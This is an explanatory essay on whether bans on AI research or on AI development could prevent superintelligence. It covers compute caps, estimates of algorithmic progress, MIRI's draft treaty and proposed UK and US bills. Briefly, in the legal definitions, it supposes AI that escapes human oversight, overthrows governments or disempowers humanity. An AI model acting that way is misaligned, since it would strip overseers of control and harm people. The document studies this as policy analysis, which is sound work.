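# Research restrictions and development restrictions as ways to prevent superintelligence: which can be enforced?

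## What is the difference between restricting AI research and restricting AI development?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Many experts worry that increasingly intelligent AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, and some of them want laws or treaties that would stop anyone from building ASI until it can be done safely. These proposals draw on two kinds of rule. A development restriction prohibits building or training certain AI systems, usually by controlling the chips and training runs those systems need. A research restriction prohibits producing or sharing certain knowledge about how to make AI more capable or cheaper to train. For example, a company that trains a forbidden model breaks a development restriction, while an academic who publishes a much cheaper way to train such a model without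 training one may break only a research restriction.

### Compute, data and algorithms

Progress in AI depends mainly on three inputs. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI systems. Data is the material a system learns from, such as text, images and computer code. The field uses "algorithms" loosely to mean methods, including a model's architecture, the procedure that adjusts the model during training, and the technique for spreading the work over thousands of chips.

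Training creates or changes a model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference runs a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. A training run is usually measured by its total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that training compute for notable systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, doubling roughly every six months. The largest runs of 2025 probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of that report on the law blog Inside Privacy.

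Algorithmic progress means finding methods that reach the same capability with less compute, or more capability with the same compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about a ninth of that in two years.

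### From an idea to a deployed system

A new method in machine learning begins as a guess that some change will help, and the guess is often wrong. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how Hugging Face, a company that publishes openly available models, tested such guesses while training SmolLM3, a small language model with 3 billion parameters. The developers started from a design that was known to work, changed something, and did a short, cheap training run to see whether the change helped. This kind of test is called an ablation. Intuition is a poor substitute for it. For example, training on scientific papers can make smaller models worse, even though it sounds like an obvious way to improve them.

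A method that passes the small test still has to work at a larger scale. Some of Hugging Face's promising small results did not hold at larger scale, and the team restarted its main run after one trillion of the planned eleven trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The full training run comes after these tests. It is usually followed by post-training, which is further training to make the model follow instructions or reason better, and then by deployment, when users get access to the finished model.

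The final training run is the best-known part of this process but accounts for a minority of the spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, over slightly later periods, the figures were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to experiments, the generation of artificial training data, and models that the companies never released. Final runs' share of the computing operations is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

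The two kinds of restriction apply to different parts of the sequence:

| Stage | What happens | Development restriction | Research restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Someone thinks of a better method | Does not apply | Can apply, mainly once people write the idea down or share it |
| Small experiment | Short training runs on a few chips | Applies only if the compute limit is very low | Applies |
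| Larger test | The same method on a bigger model | Applies if the run is over the limit | Applies |
| Full training run | Developers create the model they mean to use | Applies; this is the main target | Applies if the run uses a prohibited method |
| Deployment | Inference for users | Applies under some rules | Applies if the model itself does prohibited research |

The last row matters because of automated AI research, meaning AI research and development done largely by AI systems. If AI research is automated, a data centre that only runs finished models could also be used to do that research.

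The boundary is less clear than the table suggests, because a machine learning experiment is itself a small training run, so any limit on training also limits research to some degree. For example, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model for the original 2017 paper on the transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models. The total, including the failed variants the paper reported, was about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, all on a single machine with eight chips. The largest training runs of 2025 were more than two million times bigger. A compute threshold (the total FLOP above which authorities monitor or ban a training run) would have to be extremely low to stop an experiment the size of the transformer work.

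Researchers disagree about how much research a higher threshold would stop. Barnett catalogued 36 methods used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that a cap as low as the compute used to train GPT-2 (2019) would have ruled out only about half of them. His count covers the experiments in the papers that introduced each method. It leaves out unpublished failures and much of the later testing at scale, which can use far more compute. The important gains may come from that later testing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers extrapolated evidence that two innovations whose benefits depend on scale could account for most algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023. But Sanderson, Foley and colleagues trained small models for *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) and found a set of methods that help at every scale they tested, with a combined gain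 equal to as much as 3.5 times more compute.

Restricted research is research under a rule. It is either controlled, meaning that people may do it under monitoring, or prohibited, meaning that they may not do it at all. (Some authors use "restricted" only for the prohibited kind.) Much of the work in question is dual-use, meaning that it has both harmless and dangerous uses. For example, a cheaper training method helps a hospital train its model as much as it helps a developer work towards superintelligence.

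### A one-sentence statement and a draft treaty

The best-known call for a prohibition, the Statement on Superintelligence, covers only development. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, released it on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support (Hardin, press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). According to a later institute newsletter, the statement had almost 65,000 signatures, including those of the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

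The statement does not mention research, though some of the press described it as a call to restrict research, as in TechCentral.ie's headline *'Godfathers' of modern AI join call for cooling off of superintelligence research* (2025). It also does not set a threshold, name an agency or specify a penalty. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. The prohibition also differs slightly from other proposals in what it covers, because the institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks, rather than at *all* of them.

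The fullest draft treaty appeared a month later, from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP, the second limit being meant for models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. Developers would have to report runs above 10^22 FLOP but below the ban in advance, get approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and use methods from an approved list. Any cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, and sixteen of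 them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft also restricts research that "would materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification, including work on better AI chips. For legal purposes, it defines ASI as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It presumes that unauthorised development above the training limits is aimed at ASI, so nobody has to prove intent. The paper describes its numbers as best guesses and acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

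The limits on chips and on training runs work together. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, so they would need about two years to reach 10^24, which makes an illegal run on unmonitored hardware very slow. Training SmolLM3 took roughly 2 × 10^23 operations by the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), so even a model that small would need the inspectors' approval. DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10^24, would be illegal to train. The original transformer experiments would take sixteen H100s less than an hour at full speed. They fall far below every compute limit in the draft, so only its research restriction could apply to them.

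### What it takes to enforce a rule

Verification means gathering evidence that lets one party justifiably believe another is keeping the rules. Enforcement means deterring, stopping or punishing violations, including those found through verification. In MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, Articles VII, IX and X cover verification through checks on chips, checks on research, and intelligence sharing. They include challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of a suspected site at another party's request. Articles XI and XII cover enforcement. A state has five days to answer an inquiry, and if the coalition finds credible evidence of an attempt to build ASI, its members may impose trade restrictions and visa bans and, as a last resort, take cyber or military action.

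A restriction can fail because nobody detects a violation or because nobody acts on it. If a government openly announces a forbidden training run, the violation is known, but there may still be no response. A covert project, meaning a forbidden programme hidden from the authorities that check compliance, can continue despite the harshest penalties if nobody knows that it exists.

Whether states can realistically enforce a rule therefore depends on four conditions. First, they must be able to define a violation in advance, clearly enough that a researcher and an inspector would reach the same answer. A limit of 10^24 FLOP comes close to that, while "materially advance toward ASI" leaves a good deal to judgement. Second, they must detect the violation in time. For a training run, that means before someone can use the model; for research, it means before the result spreads, because nobody can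 take it back afterwards. Third, they must attribute the violation to a person, company or government. Scher and colleagues describe a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third; their draft makes each state responsible for the part inside its own borders. Finally, states must be able to respond in a way whose consequences they will accept, including lost trade, intrusive monitoring of their own citizens and perhaps a risk of war.

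Which restriction can be enforced may depend on who is violating it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of violator: a competent state with secret data centres, an established and generally law-abiding developer such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, and academics or small groups who may act from ideology and have few resources. A rule that constrains an established developer may do little to stop a secret state programme.

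Whether a restriction counts as enforceable also depends on how many violations are tolerable. States tolerate some violations of most laws. MIRI's drafters do not think states could tolerate even one here, because in their view a single ASI built anywhere threatens everyone. Someone who expects slower or less catastrophic dangers can accept a rule that is sometimes broken, and may judge the same evidence differently.

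### Three positions

Some people think limits on development are enough. Frontier models need thousands of expensive, traceable chips, and many new methods can be shown to work only in large training runs, so controlling large-scale compute would also slow the research that matters most.

Others, including MIRI's team, want limits on both development and research. They argue that if the law caps only the size of training runs, better methods will still let developers build increasingly capable AI under the cap.

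Others think that states cannot or should not enforce either kind of restriction. They doubt that rival governments would agree to limits or catch cheaters, and they fear that trying would damage science and give governments dangerous surveillance powers.

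## Why might a ban on building superintelligence need limits on research?

To ban superintelligence, legislators need a test that inspectors can apply before anyone builds it. Most proposals limit the amount of compute used in training, but compute is only a stand-in for what a model can do. Each year developers get more capability from the same amount of compute, so a limit that is safe when a treaty takes effect may not be safe five years later. This is the main reason some authors want to restrict research too.

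### The argument in steps

1. A model's capabilities depend on how much compute its developers use and on how good their methods and data are.
2. A compute cap limits the compute and leaves the methods and data alone.
3. Methods and data will keep improving under the cap.
4. A developer who stays under a fixed cap can therefore train a more capable model each year, and eventually a dangerous one.
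5. The number of chips that a dangerous model needs also falls each year, until it is smaller than the clusters that authorities can find.

Step 4 would happen openly, in registered data centres. Scher and colleagues report that the open models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Their draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would therefore have prohibited both. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a developer could legally train a model as capable as gpt-oss-120B after about 18 months.

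Step 5 would happen undetected. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 and, at the same rate, would need only about 1,000 in 2024. Scher considers a cluster of eight H100s effectively undetectable because he knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) writes that if the trend continued until one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, governments could probably no longer control AI through compute.

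Governments could respond by lowering the limits. But to keep the same safety margin against a threefold improvement each year, they would have to cut the limit on unmonitored clusters from sixteen H100s to one within about two and a half years. Each cut would bring more universities and small companies under monitoring.

Methods can improve through steady progress, sudden jumps or new paradigms. Steady progress is the easiest to plan for, because governments can lower a compute limit on a schedule. A sudden jump gives them no time to adjust. The usual example is the transformer, which by one estimate cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. The size of that jump depends on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al.) compared transformers with LSTMs, the architecture they replaced, and found that transformers needed 7.9 times less compute to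 reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. At the training budgets of 2017, they needed about 77 times less. If methods normally improve by a factor of three a year, a 7.2-fold jump amounts to almost two years of progress at once, and a 77-fold jump to almost four.

A new paradigm might need so little compute from the start that a compute threshold would never apply to it. Barnett treats this as more speculative, but he sees a milder version in today's "reasoning" models, which get better results by running for longer. That moves some of the compute from training to inference, where a cap on training does not apply. Scher expects that if rogue academics and small groups make any progress, it will be either slow or through a new paradigm. They are also the people chip monitoring is least likely to catch.

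### How fast do methods improve?

The usual figure of about three times a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known scores on standard collections of text. They used a formula in which a model's error at predicting text falls as its parameter count N and its training data T grow, roughly as A/N^α + B/T^β. They then multiplied N and T by factors that grow exponentially with the year, so that a newer model counts as if it were larger and had been trained on more data. In the best fit, the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to a factor of 2.8 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3.

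*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this figure with two similar ones. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed about 4 times a year, and an estimate based on the falling price of using AI models gives about 3 times. However, the 2024 estimate covers only the initial training on text, not post-training, which has contributed a large part of the recent gains.

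A later estimate is higher and much less certain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. They modelled a system's capability as k log(F) + b, where F is its training FLOP, k is the gain from extra compute, and b is the quality of its methods. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, because the developer had used the same recipe at several sizes within each family, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

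That estimate ranges from 1 to 50, mainly because k differs between model families. The Llama 2 models imply a factor of 4 a year and the Llama 3.1 models a factor of 20, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate, but for a slightly different quantity, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reproduce a capability that somebody has already reached. For each of a series of score levels on an index of ten benchmarks, the author found the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The median line fell by a factor of 16 a year, and an average using the author's own weights fell by a factor of about 60. The individual lines fell by factors ranging from 2 to almost 30,000, which reflects how few models some of them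 are based on. The author expected a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the result was largely due to two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Shah withdrew the claim after the author removed both models and got a weighted average of 44× per year and the same median. He still thought the method overestimated progress, partly because newer developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks and partly because reasoning models shift compute to inference. But he agreed that 3× per year was too low for catch-up progress. He forecast that by 29 September 2026 somebody would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a strong open model from a year earlier, with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a thirteenth of what DeepSeek used.

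These estimates differ partly because they measure different things (text prediction or benchmark scores) and count different stages of training (initial training alone or post-training as well). Much of the remaining gap may come from the advantage of going second. A follower knows that the goal is possible and can train a smaller model on the outputs of a bigger one, which is called distillation. For example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the earlier BERT with 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their 2025 calculation, while the MIRI estimate includes them.

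Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so the choice of rate depends on whether a dangerous model already exists. If a ban takes effect before anyone has trained one, nobody can distil it, and the lower rates are probably the better guide. If one already exists and its weights or outputs are available, the catch-up rate is more relevant. In the Epoch AI review, Anson Ho, who worked on both of the lower estimates, gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with a range of 2 to 50, and describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy".

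Better data may account for more of the progress in pretraining than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined openly available training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on each combination. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from almost anything. Still, if the result even partly holds at larger scales, a research restriction that covers model designs but not data would leave a large source of progress unrestricted.

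### A worked example

Suppose that a dangerous model would take D operations to train with today's methods, that an unmonitored cluster can supply C operations, and that the requirement falls by a factor of g each year. After t years the model needs D/g^t operations. The cluster can train it once that number is down to C, which gives

t = ln(D/C) / ln(g).

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. Sixteen of them, running half the time, perform an average of 8 × 10^15 operations per second, or about 2.5 × 10^23 in a year. If Shah's forecast was right, the owner of sixteen H100s could now train a model equal to DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in about 14 months.

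Nobody knows D for a superintelligence, so the table uses an assumed value of 10^27 FLOP, perhaps two or three times the largest runs of 2025. It also shows how long it takes before the same model can be trained within a legal limit of 10^24 FLOP per run.

| Yearly gain (g) | Years until a legal run of 10^24 FLOP is enough | Years until sixteen H100s running for a year are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (text prediction, 2012–2023) | 6.3 | 7.5 |
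| 6 (many benchmarks) | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 16 (catching up, median) | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 60 (catching up, weighted average) | 1.7 | 2.0 |

In every row of the table, the legal route becomes available first. A treaty that only set a cap would permit such a run, but the MIRI draft would require inspectors to approve the run and its methods, so they might stop it.

The formula is simple, so its dates are rough. If D is ten times larger, the dates are about two years later at g = 3 but only about seven months later at g = 60. The owners of a hidden cluster could also run it for longer than a year or link it to other hidden clusters. Linking four clusters would bring the dates forward by about 15 months at g = 3. However, C covers only the final training run, and developers spend most of their compute on experiments. The owners of a small cluster could hardly run those experiments, so they would depend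 on other people to find the better methods and publish them, which may well happen if research stays legal.

The formula also makes two assumptions that are harder to quantify. The first is that progress is smooth, so a single jump like the transformer could make the formula wrong by years. The second is that today's methods would produce a superintelligence with enough compute. If they would not, building one would take a new idea, and a cap on training runs does little to stop people from having it.

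### Does a compute cap already slow research?

The strongest objection is to step 3. Researchers need compute to find and test better methods, so a cap would also reduce g. If it reduced g far enough, governments would not need to restrict research.

In his 2025 count of 36 innovations, Barnett also looked at how much past research would have been possible under a cap on hardware. About half of the innovations needed less than the capacity of eight H100s. The MIRI draft would allow the capacity of 16 H100s in an uninspected building.

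His other cap, on total operations, is strict because it would cover everything that a researcher or company does over some period. The draft treaty limits each training run separately, so a researcher could do a hundred small experiments without coming near the limit.

Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations (FLOP). Several of these are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so a researcher can confirm they work without training a whole model. A limit on FLOP would not affect them, though a limit on chips might. For example, developing ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, took hardware equal to about fifty H100s.

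The objection gets stronger if past trends continue. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, Barnett found that the number of operations used grew 2.5-fold a year and hardware capacity grew 2.1-fold. At those rates, the median innovation would take about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and even fairly loose caps could then slow research. But these figures come from years when leading companies had plenty of chips, and researchers tend to use what they have. Barnett expects that under a cap they would run smaller experiments, stop the bad ones sooner and look for methods that need less compute, which are also the methods that would do the most to undermine a cap.

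DeepSeek says it trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips for Llama 3.1-405B, which performed about as well or worse. Sanderson and colleagues take this as evidence that capabilities could still improve if the supply of compute stopped growing. They also note that some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers, and that its chief executive has said the company's main problem is bans on advanced chips, not money.

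The best evidence for the objection comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes since the LSTM together cut it by a factor of 7.9, far less than the 21.7 given by multiplying the individual savings. Even after adding published estimates for untested improvements, they could account for a factor of less than 100 at small scales, compared with the factor of 22,000 that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

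They then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. Extrapolated to a typical large run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the total gain was 3,360-fold. That is the product of several factors, including 352 from the switch to transformers and 3.7 from a better balance between model size and training data. If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a stream of new ideas came from a couple of old ones that became more useful as training runs grew. A cap on compute would end that kind of progress. It would also make the next method like the transformer harder to recognise, because a method that is excellent at large scale may look mediocre in a small test.

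This result calls for caution. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, which Ho calls heroic. Gundlach and colleagues did not test changes to data and left out post-training and everything after 2023. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved in the year before its review without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

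The result is also hard to apply to the proposed caps, because the 3,360-fold gain appears at a budget about one-eightieth of the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. A developer could have achieved the full gain while obeying the treaty. The original transformer experiments also fit under every compute limit in the draft, so developers could have both discovered the transformer and exploited it under the caps.

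So a cap would probably slow research without stopping it. Experiments by Patel and Han give some idea of how much. At a fixed and very small scale, they found that recipes and data together improved by a factor of only 1.57 a year. At that rate, it would take about 18 years before sixteen H100s could train a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today. Progress under a cap would probably be faster than this, because a cap of 10^24 FLOP allows runs 100,000 times larger than theirs, and they did not study post-training or synthetic data.

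### How long might a development-only ban hold?

On these numbers, a ban that limited only training might prevent small hidden clusters from training a superintelligence for between two years and almost two decades. If the lower estimates of progress are right for a capability that nobody has reached yet, and a cap slows research somewhat, five to ten years seems more plausible than two. These estimates assume that D is 10^27. If it is 10^25 and g = 6, the ban would prevent this for about two years.

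Barnett sounds much more pessimistic. In *The Closing Window* he argues that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI progress for "more than a few months". But he is talking about progress in general. Models under a fixed cap would get noticeably better within months, long before anyone could train a superintelligence on sixteen chips. Governments trying to prevent only superintelligence have longer before they need to restrict research, but they cannot tell how much longer.

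That uncertainty is a reason to restrict research early. Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. A government that sets its compute limit too high can lower it later, but it cannot make people forget a published method. If officials wait until models under the limit look dangerous, the methods that made them dangerous will already be public.

Even imperfect research limits could delay superintelligence. Scher guesses that if states made frontier research a crime, total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because people and companies usually obey legal prohibitions and investment would shrink. He calls the figure speculative. If a tenth of the effort produced a tenth of the progress on a logarithmic scale, a yearly gain of a factor of 6 would fall to a factor of about 1.2, and the 4.6 years in the table would become 46. The real relationship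 is unlikely to be that simple, and it would change completely if AI systems did the research instead of people. But even a much weaker effect would add years if the law covered the research that matters, including work on training data.

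## Where would the law draw the line?

If a law restricts research, researchers need to know in advance what it covers. Legislators can define a violation by the project's compute use, topic or objective, by the researcher's intent, or by what the resulting AI can do. Each definition misses something, so the main proposals combine several. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues rely mostly on compute and topic. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, relies mostly on objective, intent and a list of dangerous skills in its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* for the UK. A US bill introduced in September 2026 relies mostly on capability and compute.

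### Five ways to define a violation

A compute limit is the easiest definition to check in advance. Before starting a training run, a developer can work out how many operations it will take, and the draft treaty specifies how to count them when chips use different number formats. Numerical caps are common in treaties because they prevent arguments about what the words mean. But a compute limit misses experiments that use little compute, and it covers harmless large models. Scher and colleagues therefore let the treaty's technical body exempt things like self-driving cars and medical technology.

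Capability is closer to what people worry about, and Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit it, but nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. Even a finished model is hard to judge, because under the treaty's definition of ASI, inspectors would have to find out whether the model could destroy humanity, and nobody can safely run that test.

The UK bill defines ASI as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the government, armed forces, intelligence services and police. This definition does not require general intelligence, so a specialised hacking system might qualify. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, from the same campaign, uses a different definition that also refers to escaping human oversight and upsetting international stability.

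A list of restricted topics covers experiments too small to reach a compute limit, and it applies before anyone has a result. Researchers usually know what topic they are working on, but not always where the work will lead. Important methods can also come from topics not on the list.

Researchers know their own intentions, so a ban on trying to build superintelligence gives them clear warning. LabourList's opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) proposed such a ban, on "the pursuit of superintelligence". It would be fairly easy to apply today, because many AI companies state that they want to build AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks, but they would presumably stop saying so if the pursuit became a crime. A ban based on intent also misses anyone who creates a superintelligence by accident while trying to build a better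 product.

A project's objective is what it is technically supposed to achieve, whatever the researcher's reasons for pursuing it. For example, if an engineer builds an AI system to do AI research, that is the project's objective even if she only wants to save money. Inspectors can often find the objective in a grant application or project plan. A law using this definition would miss accidental discoveries and any objective that legislators did not think of.

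### Restricted topics and a body that can change them

Article VIII of the MIRI draft sets out its research restrictions in four categories:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its capabilities or dramatically reduce the compute it needs
- methods for training a model across many locations, if they would let people develop ASI outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to get around the compute limits
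- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Chips are on the list partly because a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide. The drafters also allow for adding other approaches to AI, such as systems modelled on the brain, if they seem likely to lead to ASI.

A new Research Controls division would decide which of this research is controlled and which is prohibited, and it could review controlled research. The ban would also cover funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research, which may conflict with free speech protections in some countries.

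Article VIII exempts research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. This condition is hard to apply in advance. The inventors of the transformer were working mainly on machine translation. An official reviewing a proposal for this work in 2017 could reasonably have classed it as a specific application and approved it.

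The division can also move the boundaries as the field changes, though the United States and China can each veto a change. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body can move them immediately, so a legal project could become illegal overnight. That emergency change lapses after thirty days unless the treaty's Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, approves it.

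Developers have more certainty about training runs that need inspectors' approval, because they can look up whether a method is on the approved list. But such a list blocks every new method, even a harmless one, until somebody adds it.

### Precursors, intent and recklessness

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the UK bill as a private member's bill on 8 September 2026. Such bills very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*), and MPs often use them to draw attention to an issue (MLex, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*, 2026). The government will not support the bill but is exploring narrower measures against risks to national security (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). ControlAI drafted the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI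 Draft Bill*. That draft dates from May 2026, so the version before Parliament may differ in some details.

The draft regulates three kinds of precursor to superintelligence. One kind, precursor resources, consists of measurable inputs, and the Home Secretary must include compute among them. Large suppliers of compute would have to record who uses it and how much, but the draft sets no limit on the size of a training run.

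Precursor skills are abilities that suggest an AI system is getting close to superintelligence. The draft names four: carrying out cyberattacks, manipulating people into doing harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. An ability counts only if the system can use it without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take prescribed precautions, such as filtering their training data, to avoid "material improvements" in these skills.

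Precursor accelerants are scientific or technological objectives that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible. The draft names only one, automated AI research and development, and the Home Secretary could add others by regulation. Anyone who intentionally pursues an accelerant would commit an offence and could go to prison for life.

The same maximum sentence would apply to anyone who intentionally develops a superintelligence or helps to develop one. "Helping" includes work designed to improve a precursor skill, so prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone wanted to build a superintelligence. Somebody who deliberately trained a model to be much better at hacking could face a life sentence. Companies could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would have to order the models, code and research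 records involved to be destroyed, except for any it needed as evidence.

A person could also commit the main offence by being reckless. Prosecutors would have to show a substantial risk that the work could help to create a superintelligence, and that the person ignored this risk or went ahead when a reasonable expert would not have. If the work materially improved a precursor skill, the court would presume that the risk was substantial. If the person had also broken the rules on precautions in a way connected with the risk, that would normally be enough to prove recklessness.

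The offence of automating AI research has a possible loophole. It covers AI systems that act with "material autonomy", meaning that the system influences the aims or methods of the research and no person has approved those aims or methods before each major stage. A company could stay within the law by having an employee sign off on every stage. The draft disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement for precursor skills, but it has no such wording for automated research, so it might be enough for the employee to approve everything without reading it.

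### A capability ban and a pause

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the US bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 3 September 2026. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House a day later as H.R. 10538, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Both versions have gone to committees. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

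The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of superintelligence during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary published with the announcement, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A court might have applied that to chatbots already on sale. By the time they introduced the bill, they had narrowed this to AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", according to *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a press release in the Orlando Advocate. Somebody still has to decide what the domains are and how to count them. Both versions also cover AI that could disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

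The bill also pauses advanced AI development until a new federal department is fully staffed and has issued safety rules. The pause applies to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold the department would adjust each year. According to The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system during the pause, or deploy one that was not yet public. The threshold is ten times the limit in the MIRI draft, so the American pause would not cover a model the size of DeepSeek-V3.

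Both bills also target automated AI research. The British bill forbids people from pursuing it as an objective, while the American bill restricts AI systems that could help to create a superintelligence. Casar said that the American bill targets "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

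Individuals who recklessly break certain provisions could get up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company.

### Five projects under three laws

Suppose researchers want to start the five projects in the table below. People do all the work unless otherwise noted, and the experiments stay well below every compute limit. An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, and interpretability is research into how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour.

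| Project | MIRI draft treaty | UK bill (May draft) | US bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| An optimiser that halves the compute needed to train language models | Probably restricted | Probably legal | Legal to develop, but not to use on a covered model during the pause |
| A model that detects tumours in scans | Legal and encouraged | Legal, perhaps with light precautions | Legal, unless the developers start from a covered model |
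| A method for training one model across distant sites | Restricted | Probably legal | Legal to develop |
| An interpretability study that also improves performance | Restricted if the improvement is significant | Depends on which skills improve | Legal on smaller models; the pause may block it on covered ones |
| A faster AI chip | Restricted | Legal if people design it; an offence if they try to have AI systems do so autonomously | Probably legal |

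The texts differ most on the optimiser, the distributed training method and the chip. All three would make a compute cap less effective, but only the MIRI draft clearly restricts them. It does so because its drafters worry that better methods will eventually make small hidden clusters dangerous.

Each bill has a partial substitute. The Home Secretary could declare more efficient training an accelerant, and the new American department could lower its threshold each year. But a lower threshold does little about distributed training, because the department may never notice people who train a model across many small sites.

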